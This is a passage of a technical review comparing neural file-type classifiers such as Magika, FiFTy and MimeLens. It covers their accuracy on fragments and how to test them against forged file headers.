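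The network has changed too, as the layers in *akuna_infer/model.rs* show. Each byte now gets a vector of 64 numbers, and every four bytes form a chunk of 256 numbers, so the 2,048 bytes make 512 chunks. A convolution replaces the two dense layers and applies the same set of weights to every run of five neighbouring chunks. Each run covers 20 consecutive bytes, so it can include both halves of the ZIP closing signature. Max pooling follows as before, and the output has 214 scores.

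The normalization step in this model has separate weights for each of the 512 positions, so the same bytes can count for more at the start of a file than at the end. The argument that max pooling discards position is therefore only partly correct. Experiments would be needed to show how much the model uses position.

On the project's page, Fratantonio and colleagues report a current accuracy of about 99% on a dataset of roughly 100 million files. The reported accuracy was the same in 2024, but the number of file types has almost doubled since then.

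### A rival for text files

In September 2026, Nandan and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike published results for LABELER, a model that handles only text formats. It reads the first and last 4 kilobytes of a file and splits them into words and symbols, so "def" and "define" are different units. It keeps up to 512 units from each end. LABELER's average F1 was 0.98 on 54 types, mostly programming languages. Magika 1.0.1 scored 0.91, apparently on only the types it supports.

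LABELER had an advantage in this test because its training and test files came from the same collection of open-source code, with the same labels, while Magika was trained on different files that were labelled differently. The choice of test files also affects the scores. Magika's F1 on HTML was 94% in Google's test and 63% in CrowdStrike's, and on ASP, a format for web pages that run code on the server, it fell from 99% to 49%. The two tests used different versions of Magika, but a newer version is unlikely to be that much worse.

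LABELER and Magika both scored lowest on plain text, at 0.79 and 0.31. Nandan and colleagues note that some .txt files in the collection contain code or configuration commands. The labels follow the file names, so a classifier that recognises the commands is marked wrong. Magika's fallback may also have lowered its score. They say that Magika returns "unknown" when its confidence is low, but for text formats the generic answer is TXT. If they used Magika's final output, each uncertain answer about a Python or Perl file counted as a false positive for plain text.

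LABELER is also faster, taking 1.05 milliseconds per file against Magika's 3.85, though the researchers timed both models on random bytes, an odd choice for a text classifier. They call LABELER 28% smaller, comparing its 715 KB with the 1 MB of Magika's 2024 model. But the code of *magika 1.0.1* has settings for only two windows, so they were probably testing the newer network. The *Model Card* of a Java version of Magika gives the newer network's size as 3.2 MB, more than four times LABELER's. A specialised model doesn't help with disguised images or archives, but for text it looks like the better choice on speed and size, and probably on accuracy, although a test on files from a third source would be more convincing.

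### The bytes that no window covers

In a 10-megabyte file, the 2024 model skipped two stretches of almost 5 megabytes each. The current model skips everything between the first and last kilobyte. It gives identical scores to any two files that have the same first and last 1,024 bytes, provided neither file begins or ends with whitespace. An intact video could therefore get the same scores as a copy with its middle encrypted.

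Sampling only the ends of a file loses little accuracy on ordinary files, because most formats put their distinctive structures there. Fratantonio and colleagues, who chose short windows to keep the time per file constant, report accuracy above 99% at most file sizes, with a slight drop for files under about 100 bytes. But because the label describes only the ends, it is not evidence that the rest of the file follows the same format. An examiner who needs to know that has to parse the file or classify other parts of it separately.

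Some formats have their identifying bytes deeper in the file. An ISO disc image usually has its identifier just after byte 32,768, and the space before it is often blank. The test data in Google's code include fields for eight bytes from that position and from three later ones, but release 1.1.0 does not support them. The model therefore has to classify a disc image from its first and last kilobyte, while a libmagic rule can read the identifier directly.

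A polyglot poses a different problem, because the windows may cover the evidence for both types. In the earlier example of a photograph with a ZIP archive added at the end, the first window contains a genuine PNG header and the last contains a genuine ZIP index, but Magika still returns a single label. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest looking at the next-highest scores in such cases, but they left testing that to future work. Softmax limits this approach because the scores must add up to 1, so a file that is fully valid as both types can't score close to 1 for each.

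## Classifying fragments without a usable header

Magika reads both ends of a file, so it suits complete files. An examiner who has only one block from the middle of a disk needs a classifier that works on the body of a file, and an examiner who suspects a forged header may want one as a second check that ignores the header. The classifier's accuracy depends mostly on the file format. FiFTy, a widely used fragment classifier, recognises 99.7% of blocks from CSV files, which hold tables as plain text, but only 0.1% of blocks from 7z archives.

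### What the body still shows

Byte frequencies are the simplest clue. Suppose a 4,096-byte block from a CSV file of measurements is 75% digits, 15% commas, 5% decimal points and 5% line breaks. If the ten digits are equally common, the block's entropy is 3.6 bits per byte, and no block made of only those 13 characters can exceed 3.7. A block of the same size from a well-compressed archive has an entropy of about 7.95. The comma occurs about 614 times in the CSV block, while each of the 256 byte values occurs about 16 times in the compressed block.

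Entropy ignores the order of the bytes. A block that counts from 00 to FF sixteen times has an entropy of exactly 8, although every byte in it is predictable. Order is especially useful for recognising JPEG, whose compressed image data also has high entropy. A JPEG encoder adds 00 after any FF in that data so that a decoder won't read the FF as the start of a marker. A random 4,096-byte block contains about 16 FF bytes, and each has a 1 in 256 chance of being followed by 00. In JPEG data, nearly every FF is followed by 00. *FiFTy* (Mittal, Korus and Memon, 2020) reports that a classifier from 2006 used this pattern to find 99.2% of JPEG blocks, though it also flagged many blocks from Windows programs and ZIP archives.

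Formats with fixed-length fields contain patterns that repeat at regular distances. In an uncompressed bitmap with three bytes per pixel, for instance, each byte tends to resemble the one three places earlier. Text formats have line breaks, tags and typical words. These clues can be misleading. Mittal and colleagues found CSV files with more quotation marks than commas, which may be why their model confused some of them with HTML.

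Compression removes most of these patterns because it saves space by shortening whatever is predictable. PNG images, ZIP archives and Word documents all normally use the same compression method, Deflate, and the parts that distinguish them are mostly outside the compressed data. A model can still find some weak regularities in Deflate's output, but none in the output of good encryption.

### Models tested on the same 75 types

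Mittal and colleagues built FFT-75, a public dataset with 102,400 blocks from each of 75 file types. One version has 512-byte blocks and the other has 4,096-byte blocks. Many later researchers used it, so their scores can be compared. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 1.3%.

A small neural network that saw only 14 summary statistics, such as entropy and the average byte value, classified 46.8% of the 4,096-byte blocks correctly. Another network, which received a table of how often each pair of byte values occurs in sequence in the same blocks, reached 75.3%. The second network was also far larger, but the gap suggests that much of the usable evidence lies in which bytes are next to each other.

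FiFTy, their main model, replaces each byte with a learned vector, as Magika does. The version for 4,096-byte blocks slides 128 filters along the block, each covering 19 neighbouring positions, and keeps the strongest response in every group of four. It repeats both steps and averages the results over the whole block. The average reflects how often a pattern occurs, unlike the single maximum that Magika takes. This suits fragments because they seldom contain a pattern distinctive enough to identify the type from one match. FiFTy scored 77.5% and took about 38 seconds per gigabyte on a server's graphics processor. Sceadan, a 2013 tool that counts bytes and byte pairs, scored 69.0% and took 9 minutes per gigabyte.

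Ghaleb, Saaim and colleagues (2023), in *File Fragment Classification using Light-Weight Convolutional Neural Networks*, got slightly better results from a network with about 100,000 parameters, less than a quarter of FiFTy's. Much of that came from training on 512-byte blocks first, which added 6 to 8 points to the accuracy on 4,096-byte blocks.

A recurrent network reads a block in order and keeps a running summary, so it can relate bytes that are far apart. ByteRCNN (Skračić, Petrović and Pale, 2023) combines recurrence with convolution. Guzhov and Wirth (2025), in *Transformer-Based File Fragment Type Classification for File Carving in Digital Forensics*, list its accuracy as 71.1% on the short blocks and 83.9% on the long ones. Another model that combines both methods reached only 66.5% and 78.6%, so recurrence alone doesn't explain ByteRCNN's higher accuracy.

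Other researchers turn the block into a picture so that they can use networks designed for image recognition. In the simplest version, 4,096 bytes become a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, one per byte, so the pixel directly below any other represents the byte 64 places later. Mary and Sreeja (2026) point out in their survey of this research, *Attention and Representation Learning in Byte-Level Digital Forensics*, that this arrangement is artificial. A format that repeats every 64 bytes produces vertical stripes, but there is little reason to expect this of most formats.

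*ByteNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds its picture from shifted bits. JPEG files use Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. A code can start at any of the eight bits in a byte and run into the next byte, so the same code appears inside many different byte values. ByteNet makes eight copies of the block, each shifted one bit further than the last, so that every code starts on a byte boundary in one of them. It then places 16 neighbouring positions from all eight copies side by side in each row, which turns a 512-byte block into a picture 128 pixels wide and 497 high.

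ByteNet's best version identified 96.0% of 512-byte JPEG blocks, compared with 83.5% for FiFTy. But it has about 100 times as many parameters, and Liu and colleagues did not report testing the same network without the shifted bits. Guzhov and Wirth's CarveFormer instead arranges whole bytes in a grid and passes them to Swin Transformer V2, an image network they had first trained on ordinary pictures. It does about as well as ByteNet overall. Larger networks therefore probably account for most of the improvement over FiFTy, though the shifted bits may still help with JPEG.

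These are the accuracies on all 75 types:

| Model | What it reads | 512 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 14 numbers for each block | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| Sceadan | Counts of bytes and byte pairs | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| Byte-pair network | Table of byte pairs | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| FiFTy | Byte vectors, with convolution | 65.6% | 77.5% |
| Lightweight network | Byte vectors, with cheaper convolution | 66.3% | 79.3% |
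| ByteRCNN | Byte vectors, with recurrence and convolution | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| ByteNet, convolutional | Shifted bits as a picture | 71.0% | 82.1% |
| ByteNet, transformer-style | Shifted bits as a picture | 73.2% | 81.9% |
| CarveFormer | Bytes as a picture | 72.1% | 83.0% |

Guzhov and Wirth suspect that scores on FFT-75 are approaching a ceiling of about 73% for short blocks and 84% for long ones, because a PDF or presentation may contain a complete JPEG image. A block from inside that image is JPEG data but is labelled with the type of the outer file, so a classifier that answers JPEG is marked wrong even though both answers are reasonable.

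Zou and Liu (2026), in *Hierarchical Deep Learning for File Fragment Classification*, report 76.3% on the 512-byte blocks, above that ceiling. They sort the 75 types into eight groups and train a separate classifier for each group, so each chooses among at most 15 types. But they don't explain how they choose the group for a fragment of unknown type, and every error they describe is between types in the same group. Their model usually misclassifies XZ archives as BZ2, DjVu or DOCX, which are all in the same group as XZ. FiFTy, on longer blocks, most often mistook XZ for HEIC photographs and MOV videos, which Zou and Liu put in other groups. If they used the true type to choose the group, their 76.3% is for an easier task than the other scores.

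### How far the scores carry over to other files

Mittal and colleagues shuffled the blocks before dividing them into training and test sets, and they don't mention keeping all blocks from a file in the same set. Blocks from one file could therefore be in both sets, and a model could score higher by learning the quirks of particular files.

Some of FiFTy's results are hard to explain by format alone. Windows programs (EXE) and libraries (DLL) share a format, yet FiFTy recognised 2.7% of the EXE blocks and 91.7% of the DLL blocks. Perhaps many of the EXE samples were installers full of compressed data. Excel's XLSX and Word's DOCX are both ZIP archives that contain mostly XML, but FiFTy scored 97.2% on XLSX and 60.6% on DOCX.

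FiFTy also did worse on files from other collections. Its accuracy fell to 55.9% on 4,096-byte blocks of 14 file types from GovDocs, a large collection of files from US government websites. On 512-byte blocks from a 2006 data-recovery contest, with only six types, it was 41.4%. Some of these errors come from images inside documents and from mislabelled text files, so overfitting doesn't account for the whole drop. Still, an examiner's disk is more likely to resemble these collections than the test half of a shuffled dataset.

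Tazi, El-Yahyaoui and Lahsen-Cherif (2026), in *Enhanced File Fragment Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a stricter method on 16 file types from GovDocs, assigning each file to one data split before cutting it into fragments and skipping its first 512 bytes. Their network treats each 4,096-byte fragment as a 64-by-64 image and includes an attention module that learns to weight some features and regions more than others. Accuracy on 227,205 test fragments was 78.4%, lower than in their earlier tests with shuffled fragments. The average F1 over types was 0.725, with 0.93 for CSV, 0.78 for JPEG and 0.29 for PNG.

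That 78.4% doesn't show that the model is better than FiFTy, because it chose among 16 types and FiFTy chose among 75. Liu and colleagues' transformer-style model scored 79.2%, but it used a different selection of 16 GovDocs types and a different split, so comparing it with the 78.4% isn't fair either. The PNG results are more informative. FiFTy found 88% of PNG blocks among 75 types, while Tazi and colleagues' model found 41% among 16. PNG was rare in Tazi and colleagues' data, which may have lowered their model's score, but the gap suggests that some of FiFTy's success with PNG depended on the files in FFT-75.

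The 97.6% accuracy that St. Germain and Angichiodo report is for whole files, not fragments. They used 2,860 GovDocs files of 11 types and reduced each file to a histogram, the share of its bytes that have each value. In their semi-supervised adversarial training, one network generates fake histograms while another learns to detect the fakes and to name the file type of the real ones. The second network can also learn from unlabelled files, because detecting fakes doesn't require labels. The test set was a fifth of the files, or 572, so the model made about 14 mistakes. A histogram of one 4,096-byte block is much noisier than that of a whole file, and the block may not resemble the rest of the file, so we can infer little from this result about accuracy on fragments.

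### How MimeLens learns from random windows

Bommarito designed MimeLens to classify bytes from anywhere in a file. Training starts with a transformer encoder, which receives windows that start at random positions in unlabelled files, so far more of its training data comes from file bodies than from headers. Training hides 30% of each window, and the encoder learns to predict the hidden parts from the rest. Bommarito then freezes the encoder and trains a simple classifier on its output, a list of 512 numbers averaged over the window, to choose among libmagic's 125 MIME types.

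He trained versions with different tokens, the units in which the encoder reads its input. In the byte version, each byte is a token. The others use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges common adjacent pairs, so that a frequent sequence becomes one token. Their vocabularies have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 tokens.

The main models accept 1,022 tokens of content. In a 4,096-byte block, that covers 1,022 bytes with the byte version, about 1,765 with the 16,000-token vocabulary, and 2,134 with the largest vocabulary. On the beginnings of files, the 16,000-token version performed slightly better than the byte version, but Bommarito found no reliable difference when he limited both to the same 1,022 bytes. The advantage came from covering more of the file, and there is little sign that merged bytes are a better representation in themselves.

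He used a different version in each of his three main comparisons:

| Test | MimeLens version | MimeLens | libmagic | Magika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings of 1,024 files | 16,000 tokens | 0.829 | – | 0.722 |
| First packet of 498 files | Bytes | 0.855 | 0.739 | 0.588 |
| 980 blocks from inside files | 65,000 tokens | 0.266 | 0.093 | 0.112 |

All the scores are top-1 accuracy measured against libmagic's label for the whole file.

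### File openings and single packets

The test on file openings is the closest to Magika's intended use. Magika scored 0.653 when type names had to match exactly, partly because it labels a Python script text/x-python and libmagic labels it text/x-script.python. Bommarito made a list of 21 equivalent names, which raised Magika's score to 0.722. He built the list from Magika's most common disagreements in the same collection of files, so he presents the remaining gap of 10.7 points as a diagnosis rather than a benchmark result.

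The average also hides large differences between types. MimeLens agreed with libmagic on 68% of C files and 97% of old Excel files, compared with 4% and 57% for Magika. Magika was right on every GIF and WebP image, while MimeLens was right on only 22% and 17%. Both formats have clear signatures near the start, which a libmagic rule finds at once. MimeLens probably misses them because it averages over the whole window, so a few distinctive bytes have little effect.

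MimeLens is also slower than Magika. Its 16,000-token version took 202 milliseconds per sample on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for Magika. A graphics card reduced MimeLens's time to 8.7 milliseconds. Magika therefore remains more practical for sorting complete files, especially when many of them are images.

For the packet test, Bommarito sent 500 files across a local network connection in packets that each held up to 1,448 bytes of file data, and captured 498 of the files intact. The byte version of MimeLens scored 0.855 from the first packet alone. More packets made no difference, because the model already had all the bytes it could read. Magika had less information than usual, because it normally uses the last kilobyte of a file as well as the first, and here Bommarito padded the end of its input with zeros. He also seems to have compared labels directly in this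 test, so differences in naming may have lowered Magika's score again.

The result shows that MimeLens can classify a file from its first kilobyte, which is useful for checking an upload before it finishes. Because the first packet always contains the file's header, the result doesn't show that the model can classify a packet from the middle of a transfer. Bommarito acknowledges this and leaves tests on mid-transfer packets, lost packets and encrypted connections to later work.

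### Blocks from the middle of files

The disk test does remove the header. Bommarito filled a 1 GB disk image with 3,066 files of 99 types, with no type taking up more than 5% of the space. Of the 1,000 blocks he sampled, 980 came from somewhere other than the start of a file. The best version of MimeLens identified 26.6% of them, libmagic 9.3% and Magika 11.2%. Several blocks often came from one file, so he calculated the uncertainty by resampling files. The 95% interval for MimeLens, 22% to 32%, doesn't overlap with the other tools' intervals. The byte version scored about the same on other disk layouts and on a second file system, between 18% and 23%.

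The lead is real, but it comes from few types. Bommarito gives results by type for the byte version, which scored 21.9% overall:

| Type of the file | Blocks | MimeLens, bytes | libmagic | Magika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG image | 53 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CSV | 32 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain text | 45 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Generic binary data | 42 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gzip | 64 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
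| PNG | 38 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ZIP | 35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| JPEG | 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four rows account for about 151 of MimeLens's 215 correct answers. SVG, a format that describes drawings in XML text, makes up 52 of these. libmagic got none of those blocks right, so they represent over two-fifths of MimeLens's lead over it. The SVG blocks came from a handful of files, so a different selection of drawings could change the overall score noticeably. Magika recognised every CSV block, so an examiner with text fragments has reason to run both Magika and MimeLens.

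Bommarito is right that blocks from inside encrypted files are opaque to any classifier, but his same claim about compressed files is too strong for JPEG. Tazi and colleagues' model identified 91% of JPEG fragments after they had removed the first 512 bytes of each file, and none of the test files had been in its training data. MimeLens's score of zero on JPEG must therefore have another cause. Bommarito's description of the disk test implies that the final classifier learned its labels from the openings of files, even though the encoder had trained on random windows. In that case, the classifier would have learned what the start of a JPEG looks like and then been tested on blocks from the middle.

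A larger model didn't help on the disk blocks. MimeLens's smallest encoder, which has a twelfth of the parameters of the largest, scored 25.3%, and the difference between the two was well within the margin of error. On first packets, the byte version improved from 68.5% with the smallest encoder to 85.5% with the largest. Extra capacity seems to help when the input has a header to interpret.

### When the right answer comes from libmagic

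Bommarito used libmagic's output as the correct labels for 28,498 files, which takes little effort but builds libmagic's mistakes into both the training and the test. On a file that libmagic mislabeled, a model scores higher by repeating the mistake than by giving the true type.

This matters most for text, where libmagic did far worse than Magika in Google's tests. In Bommarito's comparison, Magika and libmagic gave different labels for about 96% of C files, and it isn't obvious which tool was wrong. Independently checking a few dozen of those files would help settle it. Without that check, MimeLens's advantage on source code could come partly from reproducing libmagic's labels, whether or not they are correct.

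Because the labels came from libmagic, its own score of 0.739 in the packet test is the rate at which it gives the same answer for the first 1,448 bytes as for the whole file. In the disk test, 42 of the blocks came from files that libmagic had labelled as generic binary data, so the "correct" answer for those blocks was that libmagic didn't recognise the file.

Signature-based labels can be wrong for forged files. When the first 16 bytes of holiday.png, a disguised ZIP archive, are all forged, libmagic identifies it as a PNG, so a model that recognised the ZIP structure would be marked wrong. A few such files would hardly affect the training of a large model, but a test set labelled this way can't show whether the model identifies files correctly despite a false signature. Testing that requires files whose type is known from another source, such as the program that created them.

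### Blocks that call for abstention

FiFTy has no "unknown" label, so it must assign one of its 75 types to every block. When the data is too dense to identify, it often labels the data HEIC, a photo format that recent iPhones use. It gave that label to 48% of blocks from 7z archives, 46% from XZ archives and 40% from Windows programs, but to only half of the real HEIC blocks. Since FFT-75 has equal numbers of every type, at most about 13% of the blocks that FiFTy labelled HEIC were HEIC. An examiner who trusted the label could report thousands of photographs on a disk that held only archives.

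MimeLens can label a fragment application/octet-stream, which means generic binary data. In Bommarito's encrypted-disk test, the byte version gave this label to 99.3% of the blocks and labeled the rest as a type of compressed archive. The generic label was sensible, but the model assigned it with high confidence, so a rule that rejects only low-confidence answers would have accepted most of these blocks as identified. Software that uses the model has to treat this label as an abstention, whatever the score.

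Bommarito recommends that the software first set aside blocks whose entropy suggests compressed, encrypted or media content. It should then accept a specific type only above a threshold chosen for that type, and label everything else opaque. In his calibration tests, rejecting the least confident fifth of the answers raised accuracy on the rest by 5 to 10 percentage points. He doesn't report how the full procedure performs on the disk blocks.

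The first step would also discard JPEG blocks, which have high entropy but are often identifiable. It would be better to run a dedicated JPEG detector before the entropy check. Mittal and colleagues trained one that was 99.2% accurate on 4,096-byte blocks from FFT-75 and 88.3% accurate on GovDocs. Some of the GovDocs errors were probably images inside documents, where "JPEG" is a fair description of the block and may be what the examiner wants to know.

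A block's label is also more useful for deciding what to check first than as a final answer. *Scalpel3* describes a file-recovery program that can use classifier scores to choose which blocks to try first when reassembling a file. Format-specific code then checks whether the result is valid. A wrong score slows recovery, but it can't make an invalid PNG pass its checksums.

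## Testing a classifier against forged headers

The published scores for Magika, FiFTy and MimeLens come mostly from files with genuine signatures or blocks with no signature. To measure how a false signature affects a classifier, a tester has to forge headers on files of known type and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. The test is easy to run, but mistakes in its design can make a weak classifier look strong.

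### Divide the files first

The tester should assign each original file to the training set or the test set before cutting it into fragments or altering it. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship attribution in Romanian texts, states the rule formally: each source text belongs to only one set, and all its fragments go in that set. The shuffled blocks used for FiFTy may have broken this rule.

Even standard benchmarks often have test sets that are not independent of their training sets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) found this problem in 41 of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, which researchers use to compare time series classifiers. In 17 of the 41, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series. In the other 24, the two sets shared sources in a way that the task does not allow, such as hand movements by the same five people.

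Comparing hashes finds exact copies but not near copies. Bommarito separated his training and test files by SHA-256, a hash that changes completely if one byte changes. He warns that text files with the same boilerplate may still be in both sets and may have raised his scores. Forgery makes this problem worse, because an altered copy of a training file has a new hash and would be counted as a new file. When Koch and colleagues built their polyglots, they combined only files that were not in the training or test set on their own, so that a model couldn't learn to treat a familiar file with extra data as a polyglot.

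The tester should also record each file's true type before forging its header.

### Make several altered copies of each test file

Each kind of forgery needs its own copy:

| Copy | Change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | New extension, same bytes | Whether the tool uses the name |
| Erased | Zeros over the signature | How much the model needs the true signature |
| Randomised | Random bytes over the signature | The same, without a run of zeros |
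| Short replacement | Another type's signature | Whether a false signature outweighs the rest |
| Long replacement | All the constant opening bytes of another type | The same, against a more careful forger |
| Prefix | Unrelated bytes in front | How much the model depends on position |
| Polyglot | A second valid file added | Whether the tool reports either type or both |

The randomised copy also serves as a control. Putting a PNG signature on a ZIP archive removes evidence for ZIP and adds evidence for PNG, while random bytes in the same place only do the first. Suppose a model recognises 90% of clean archives, 85% with random bytes and 40% with a PNG signature. Then 45 of the 50 percentage points lost come from the false signature. Zeros are a less neutral control, because MP4 videos and Windows icons normally begin with zero bytes.

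With 20 types there are 380 ways to disguise one type as another, so it makes sense to start with those a forger would want, such as an archive or a program disguised as a picture. The results for each combination should be kept separate, because a model might detect one disguise but miss another. For example, a PDF's signature can be as short as four bytes, whereas a PNG starts with 16 constant bytes.

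### Compare each file with itself

The tester then runs the same version of the model, with the same settings, on each clean file and all its altered copies. Comparing the model's answers on each altered copy and its original shows how many answers changed, which overall accuracy can hide. If accuracy on 1,000 files falls from 80% to 70%, the forgery may have spoiled 100 correct answers, or it may have spoiled 250 and corrected 150 others by luck. The model is much less stable in the second case. Using the same files for both scores also prevents the tester from mistaking a harder set of files for an effect of the forgery.

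A report should give the share of forged files that a classifier assigned to the forger's chosen type, as well as the share it identified correctly. Suppose two models each identify 700 of 1,000 forged files. For the other 300, one model always returns the forger's type, while the other returns "unknown" for 280 and the forger's type for 20. Both have a top-1 accuracy of 70%, but the second is far safer for an examiner to use.

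The choice of average also affects the reported accuracy. Tazi and colleagues report 78.4%, which falls to 76.0% when every type has the same weight, because weak results on rare types then count for more. Reporting results for each type avoids having to choose between averages.

### Count files when calculating uncertainty

Fragments from one file resemble each other, so a thousand fragments from ten files provide much less evidence than a thousand from different files. *SIFT* used 47,482 fragments from only 140 files, seven of each of 20 types. If a classifier got 90% of the fragments right, treating every fragment as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the fragments of each file were all right or all wrong together, and each file counted equally, the margin would be about 5 points. The real margin is between these figures.

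Bommarito's disk test used 980 blocks from 254 files, including 36 from a single file, and he accounted well for the dependence between blocks from the same file. His cluster bootstrap draws files at random, allowing repeats, includes all the sampled blocks of each file drawn, and recalculates the accuracy. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Treating the blocks as independent would have narrowed his best model's interval from 22–32% to about 24–29%.

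In a forgery test, each draw should include the clean file together with all of its altered copies, because copies of the same file are not independent samples. The tester should calculate the interval for the change in accuracy.

### MimeLens with a damaged header

Bommarito damaged the headers of 1,024 test files in five ways. The last five columns of this table give the change in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, when he zeroed or randomised the opening bytes or put 8 KB of unrelated ones in front:

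| Input units | Clean, long context | Clean, short context | 4 zeroed | 16 zeroed | 64 zeroed | 4 randomised | 8 KB in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 81.3% | 81.7% | −3.5 | −9.2 | −29.7 | −2.7 | −78.7 |
| 4K vocabulary | 79.3% | 81.0% | −3.7 | −6.0 | −12.4 | −1.6 | −80.5 |
| 16K vocabulary | 79.9% | 80.0% | −1.4 | −6.0 | −12.6 | −1.5 | −79.5 |
| 64K vocabulary | 72.7% | 78.2% | −2.9 | −7.2 | −14.4 | −2.5 | −77.7 |

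All the changes are for the short-context models, which accept 256 tokens, including two markers. The main MimeLens models accept 1,024.

Damaging four bytes lowers every model's score by less than 4 points, so none of them depends entirely on the shortest signatures. Zeroing 64 bytes has a much larger effect, especially on the byte model, whose score falls from 81.7% to 52.0%. That model reads only the first 254 bytes, so the zeros replace a quarter of its input. The model with a 16K vocabulary reads about 440 bytes of a typical file, so more of its input remains intact. A long-context byte model reads 1,022 bytes and might lose less, but Bommarito doesn't report that test.

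The collapse with 8 KB in front is simpler to explain. None of these models reads far enough to reach the original file, so they classify only the unrelated bytes, from which no classifier could reliably identify the file. The byte model still gives the original file's label 3.0% of the time, and the others do so 0.5% of the time. Classifying several parts of a suspect file would help with this problem. MimeLens can take a window from anywhere in the file, so an examiner could give it bytes from beyond the prefix. A more informative test would add only 32, 64 or 128 bytes, so that the models still read part of the original file.

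Bommarito's table doesn't support his recommendation of the long-context model with the 64K vocabulary for files with damaged headers. He calls it "the most robust cell to header corruption", but the losses he quotes for it, 7 to 14 points, belong to the short-context version. Among the short-context models, the 16K model loses less than the 64K model in all four tests that damage the header in place, and the 4K model loses less in three of them. The 64K model has the smallest loss only with the 8 KB prefix, because it started with the lowest clean accuracy and so had less accuracy to lose.

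He attributes the supposed advantage to wider tokens carrying information from deeper in the file. This could explain why the byte model does worse than the other three, but if it were right, the widest tokens should do best, and they do worst of those three. The differences among the three are small. With 64 bytes zeroed, the 16K and 64K models differ by 1.8 points, or about 18 files, and the test used one trained copy of each model and reported no confidence intervals. The evidence favours merged bytes over single bytes when much of a short window is missing, but it doesn't favour any one vocabulary. For damaged headers, the 16K model is a more sensible choice than the 64K model because it is also more accurate on clean files.

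### Erasing a signature and inserting a false one

None of these five changes deliberately inserts another type's signature. A model can classify files well when their signatures are erased and still misclassify them when they carry a false one.

A hypothetical classifier for two types, ZIP and PNG, adds up the evidence for each and applies softmax. A signature adds 5 points to its type, and the rest of one archive adds 3 points to ZIP. The intact archive has 8 points for ZIP and none for PNG, so its ZIP score is above 99.9%. Erasing the signature leaves 3 points for ZIP and none for PNG, and the ZIP score is still 95%. Replacing the ZIP signature with a PNG one gives 3 points for ZIP and 5 for PNG, so the PNG score is 88%.

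Real networks combine evidence in more complex ways than this, and one might learn to ignore a signature that conflicts with all the bytes after it. Magika had little chance to learn this, because the binary files in its training data had signatures that agreed with their labels. A replacement test is needed to show how it handles such a conflict.

### The replacement tests from 2017

In *File Type Identification*, Karampidis and Papadourakis (2017) tested a small neural network, an older kind of model, on files with forged signatures. They gave 168 JPEG, 168 PNG and 168 GIF images a .pdf extension and replaced their signatures with the bytes 25 50 44 46 (%PDF). The network identified all the JPEGs and GIFs and 166 of the PNGs, but labelled the other two PNGs as PDFs. Both had large areas of a single colour or very similar colours, which Karampidis and Papadourakis suggest made them resemble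 documents.

The result is convincing for this model and unsurprising given its design. The network's input was how often each of 44 selected byte values occurred in the whole file, relative to the most frequent value. It received no information about where the bytes occurred, and a forged signature barely changes these counts in a large file. The experiment therefore supports the idea that whole-file byte counts resist a forged header, but it is poor evidence about a model like Magika, which reads the opening bytes in detail and may give them much more weight.

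The files were also quite uniform. The PDFs were theses from one college, and the PNG and GIF images were converted from JPEGs. To check that the network hadn't merely learned to recognise the conversion program, Karampidis and Papadourakis repeated the experiment with a different converter. They retrained the network on files from the new converter, and it identified 160 of the 168 forged PNGs and misclassified the other eight as PDFs. But the retrained network could have learned to recognise the new converter instead. Training on one converter's files and testing on the other's would have been a better check.

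Karampidis and Kavallieratou, with Papadourakis, compared the network with four other standard classifiers in *Comparison of Classification Algorithms for File Type Detection* (2017). All five recognised more than 99% of the forged JPEG and GIF images. PNG was harder:

| Classifier | Clean PNGs identified | Forged PNGs identified | Forged PNGs labelled PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.3% | 98.8% | 2 of 168 |
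| Nearest neighbour | 97.5% | 93.5% | 3 of 168 |
| Decision tree | 96.0% | 93.5% | 3 of 168 |
| Support vector machine | 98.6% | 92.3% | 8 of 168 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5% | 89.3% | 6 of 168 |

The lower scores in the third column may not be due to the forgery, because the clean and forged scores come from test sets of different sizes and there is no comparison of each image before and after. Logistic regression misclassified 18 forged PNGs, 12 of them as JPEG or GIF, which a false PDF signature doesn't obviously explain. Those images may have been harder to classify even before the forgery. The published results for the decision tree and the nearest-neighbour method are also identical for every forged type and every predicted type. This may be coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely.

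Nobody appears to have published a replacement test of Magika, MimeLens, FiFTy or any other current byte-level neural classifier. More generally, Mary and Sreeja (2026) report in *Adversarial Shadows in Digital Forensics*, a survey of attacks on fragment classifiers, that the field lacks robust evaluation methods and its own benchmarks for such attacks. Running the test on a model as fast as Magika would take little compute, and most of the time would go into collecting files whose true type doesn't depend on their signature.

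### How many alerts are right

An examiner with a large collection might run a classifier on every file and flag those whose content seems to contradict their metadata. The usefulness of the flags depends heavily on how rare disguised files are. Suppose that a collection contains a million files and 1 in 1,000 is disguised. A detector that catches 99% of disguised files and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones produces:

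- 990 true alerts, from 1,000 disguised files;
- 9,990 false alerts, from 999,000 honest files.

Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts (9%) are correct. In general, if a share π of files is disguised, and the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of correct alerts is dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

| Disguised files | Honest files flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
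|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

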